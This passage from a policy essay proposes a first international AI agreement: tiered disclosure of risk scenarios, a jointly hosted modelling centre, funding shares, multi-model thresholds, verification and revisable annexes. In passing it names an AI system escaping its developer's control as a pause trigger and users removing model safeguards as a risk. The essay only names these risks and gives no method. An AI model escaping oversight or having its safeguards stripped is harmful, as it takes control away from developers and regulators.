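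A detailed attack scenario could also help an attacker. Delegates rarely need the details, because they can compare two safeguards without knowing how to break into a power station. The tiered disclosure discussed at the 2026 workshop would therefore suit them, with security-cleared experts from several countries reviewing the full scenarios. Even a short summary that ranks the safeguards could show attackers which one matters most.

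Whoever picks the scenarios can leave out inconvenient dangers. A company that publishes open-weight models, for example, might want to omit scenarios in which users remove the safeguards, a risk that developers acknowledged in the Paris Call. At Würzburg in 1987, experts who doubted an American assumption asked for extra model runs with different values. An AI agreement could let every party request extra runs and require all requests to be published, including refused ones. Parties might then request so many scenarios that each could find one it liked, so the modellers should also run a short set of compulsory scenarios.

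Finally, figures for each country could show a hesitant government that it would lose from an agreement. This objection is stronger for shared benefits, since few governments can tell how much their economies will gain from AI, than for limits on training, where the United States and China already know that most of the restrictions would fall on them. The modellers could show the results only to a small negotiating group, as they did in the seabed talks, but large countries would hire economists to make their own estimates and small ones would have to guess. Publishing the losses together with an offer of compensation would be better.

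### A possible design for a first agreement

A first agreement could combine incident reports, common tests and a threshold above which governments must hold talks. A small scientific centre would compare risk models, but none of the initial duties would depend on its results.

The centre needs a host that both Washington and Beijing can accept. The UN's AI panel would be an awkward choice, because its mandate excludes military AI and the United States voted against appointing its members. A research institute outside the UN, with American and Chinese scientists on its governing council, would be closer to what IIASA was during the Cold War. Either government could still refuse to let its best-informed experts take part. An institute that depends on the goodwill of both might also avoid the questions they find most sensitive.

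Interested governments could fund the modelling centre voluntarily at first and move to compulsory shares later, as governments did for EMEP. No country should pay more than about a quarter of the cost. If the centre cost 20 million a year, it would lose at most about 5 million when one government withdrew. AI companies should give access to their systems but no money for the modelling. The move to compulsory shares is the weak point, because it would probably need a treaty that some governments would not ratify.

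At least three teams should build risk models, with different experts and, where possible, different data. The parties should decide beforehand what to do when the models disagree. Suppose they set a threshold of a 10% chance of severe harm, and the models give 5%, 12% and 40%. The parties could agree to meet if one model is above the threshold, add extra safeguards if two are, and pause only if all three are. In this case they would meet and add safeguards but not pause.

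MIRI would probably object that this requires the most proof for the only measure it considers adequate. That is a strong objection if the models all miss the same thing, as the ozone models did. The parties could partly address it by agreeing to pause after certain events, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, whatever the models show.

Each government would report test results and incidents from its own territory, and experts from other countries would review the methods. In the acid rain talks, each country mainly checked its own figures with IIASA. An AI agreement needs stricter review because nothing like an air monitoring station can measure AI risk from outside. The nearest substitutes are the supply chain records, electricity use, inspections and other sources that Scher and colleagues would use to find hidden chips. These could reveal a large secret computing centre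 but not what its AI can do. They would also miss more as developers learned to train capable systems on fewer chips.

Thresholds should be in an annex that the parties can change without a new treaty, like the schedules under the Montreal Protocol. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil suggest reviewing a computing threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. The ozone treaty's six-month notice period would be rather slow. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then by the end of those six months a fixed limit would allow training equivalent to using about 40% more computing at the start.

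MIRI's draft would speed up decisions by giving control to an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. Other countries would have to accept limits they had little part in setting. If every party had a vote, foreign governments could tighten the rules for American companies after the United States had signed, which is close to what Trump has said he opposes. An opt-out would make signing easier, but the countries with the most advanced AI would be the most likely to use it.

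The governments that signed the Paris Call could start without the United States or China, and Anthropic and OpenAI could contribute their own test results. But about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in those two countries, so the centre would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose about most of it.
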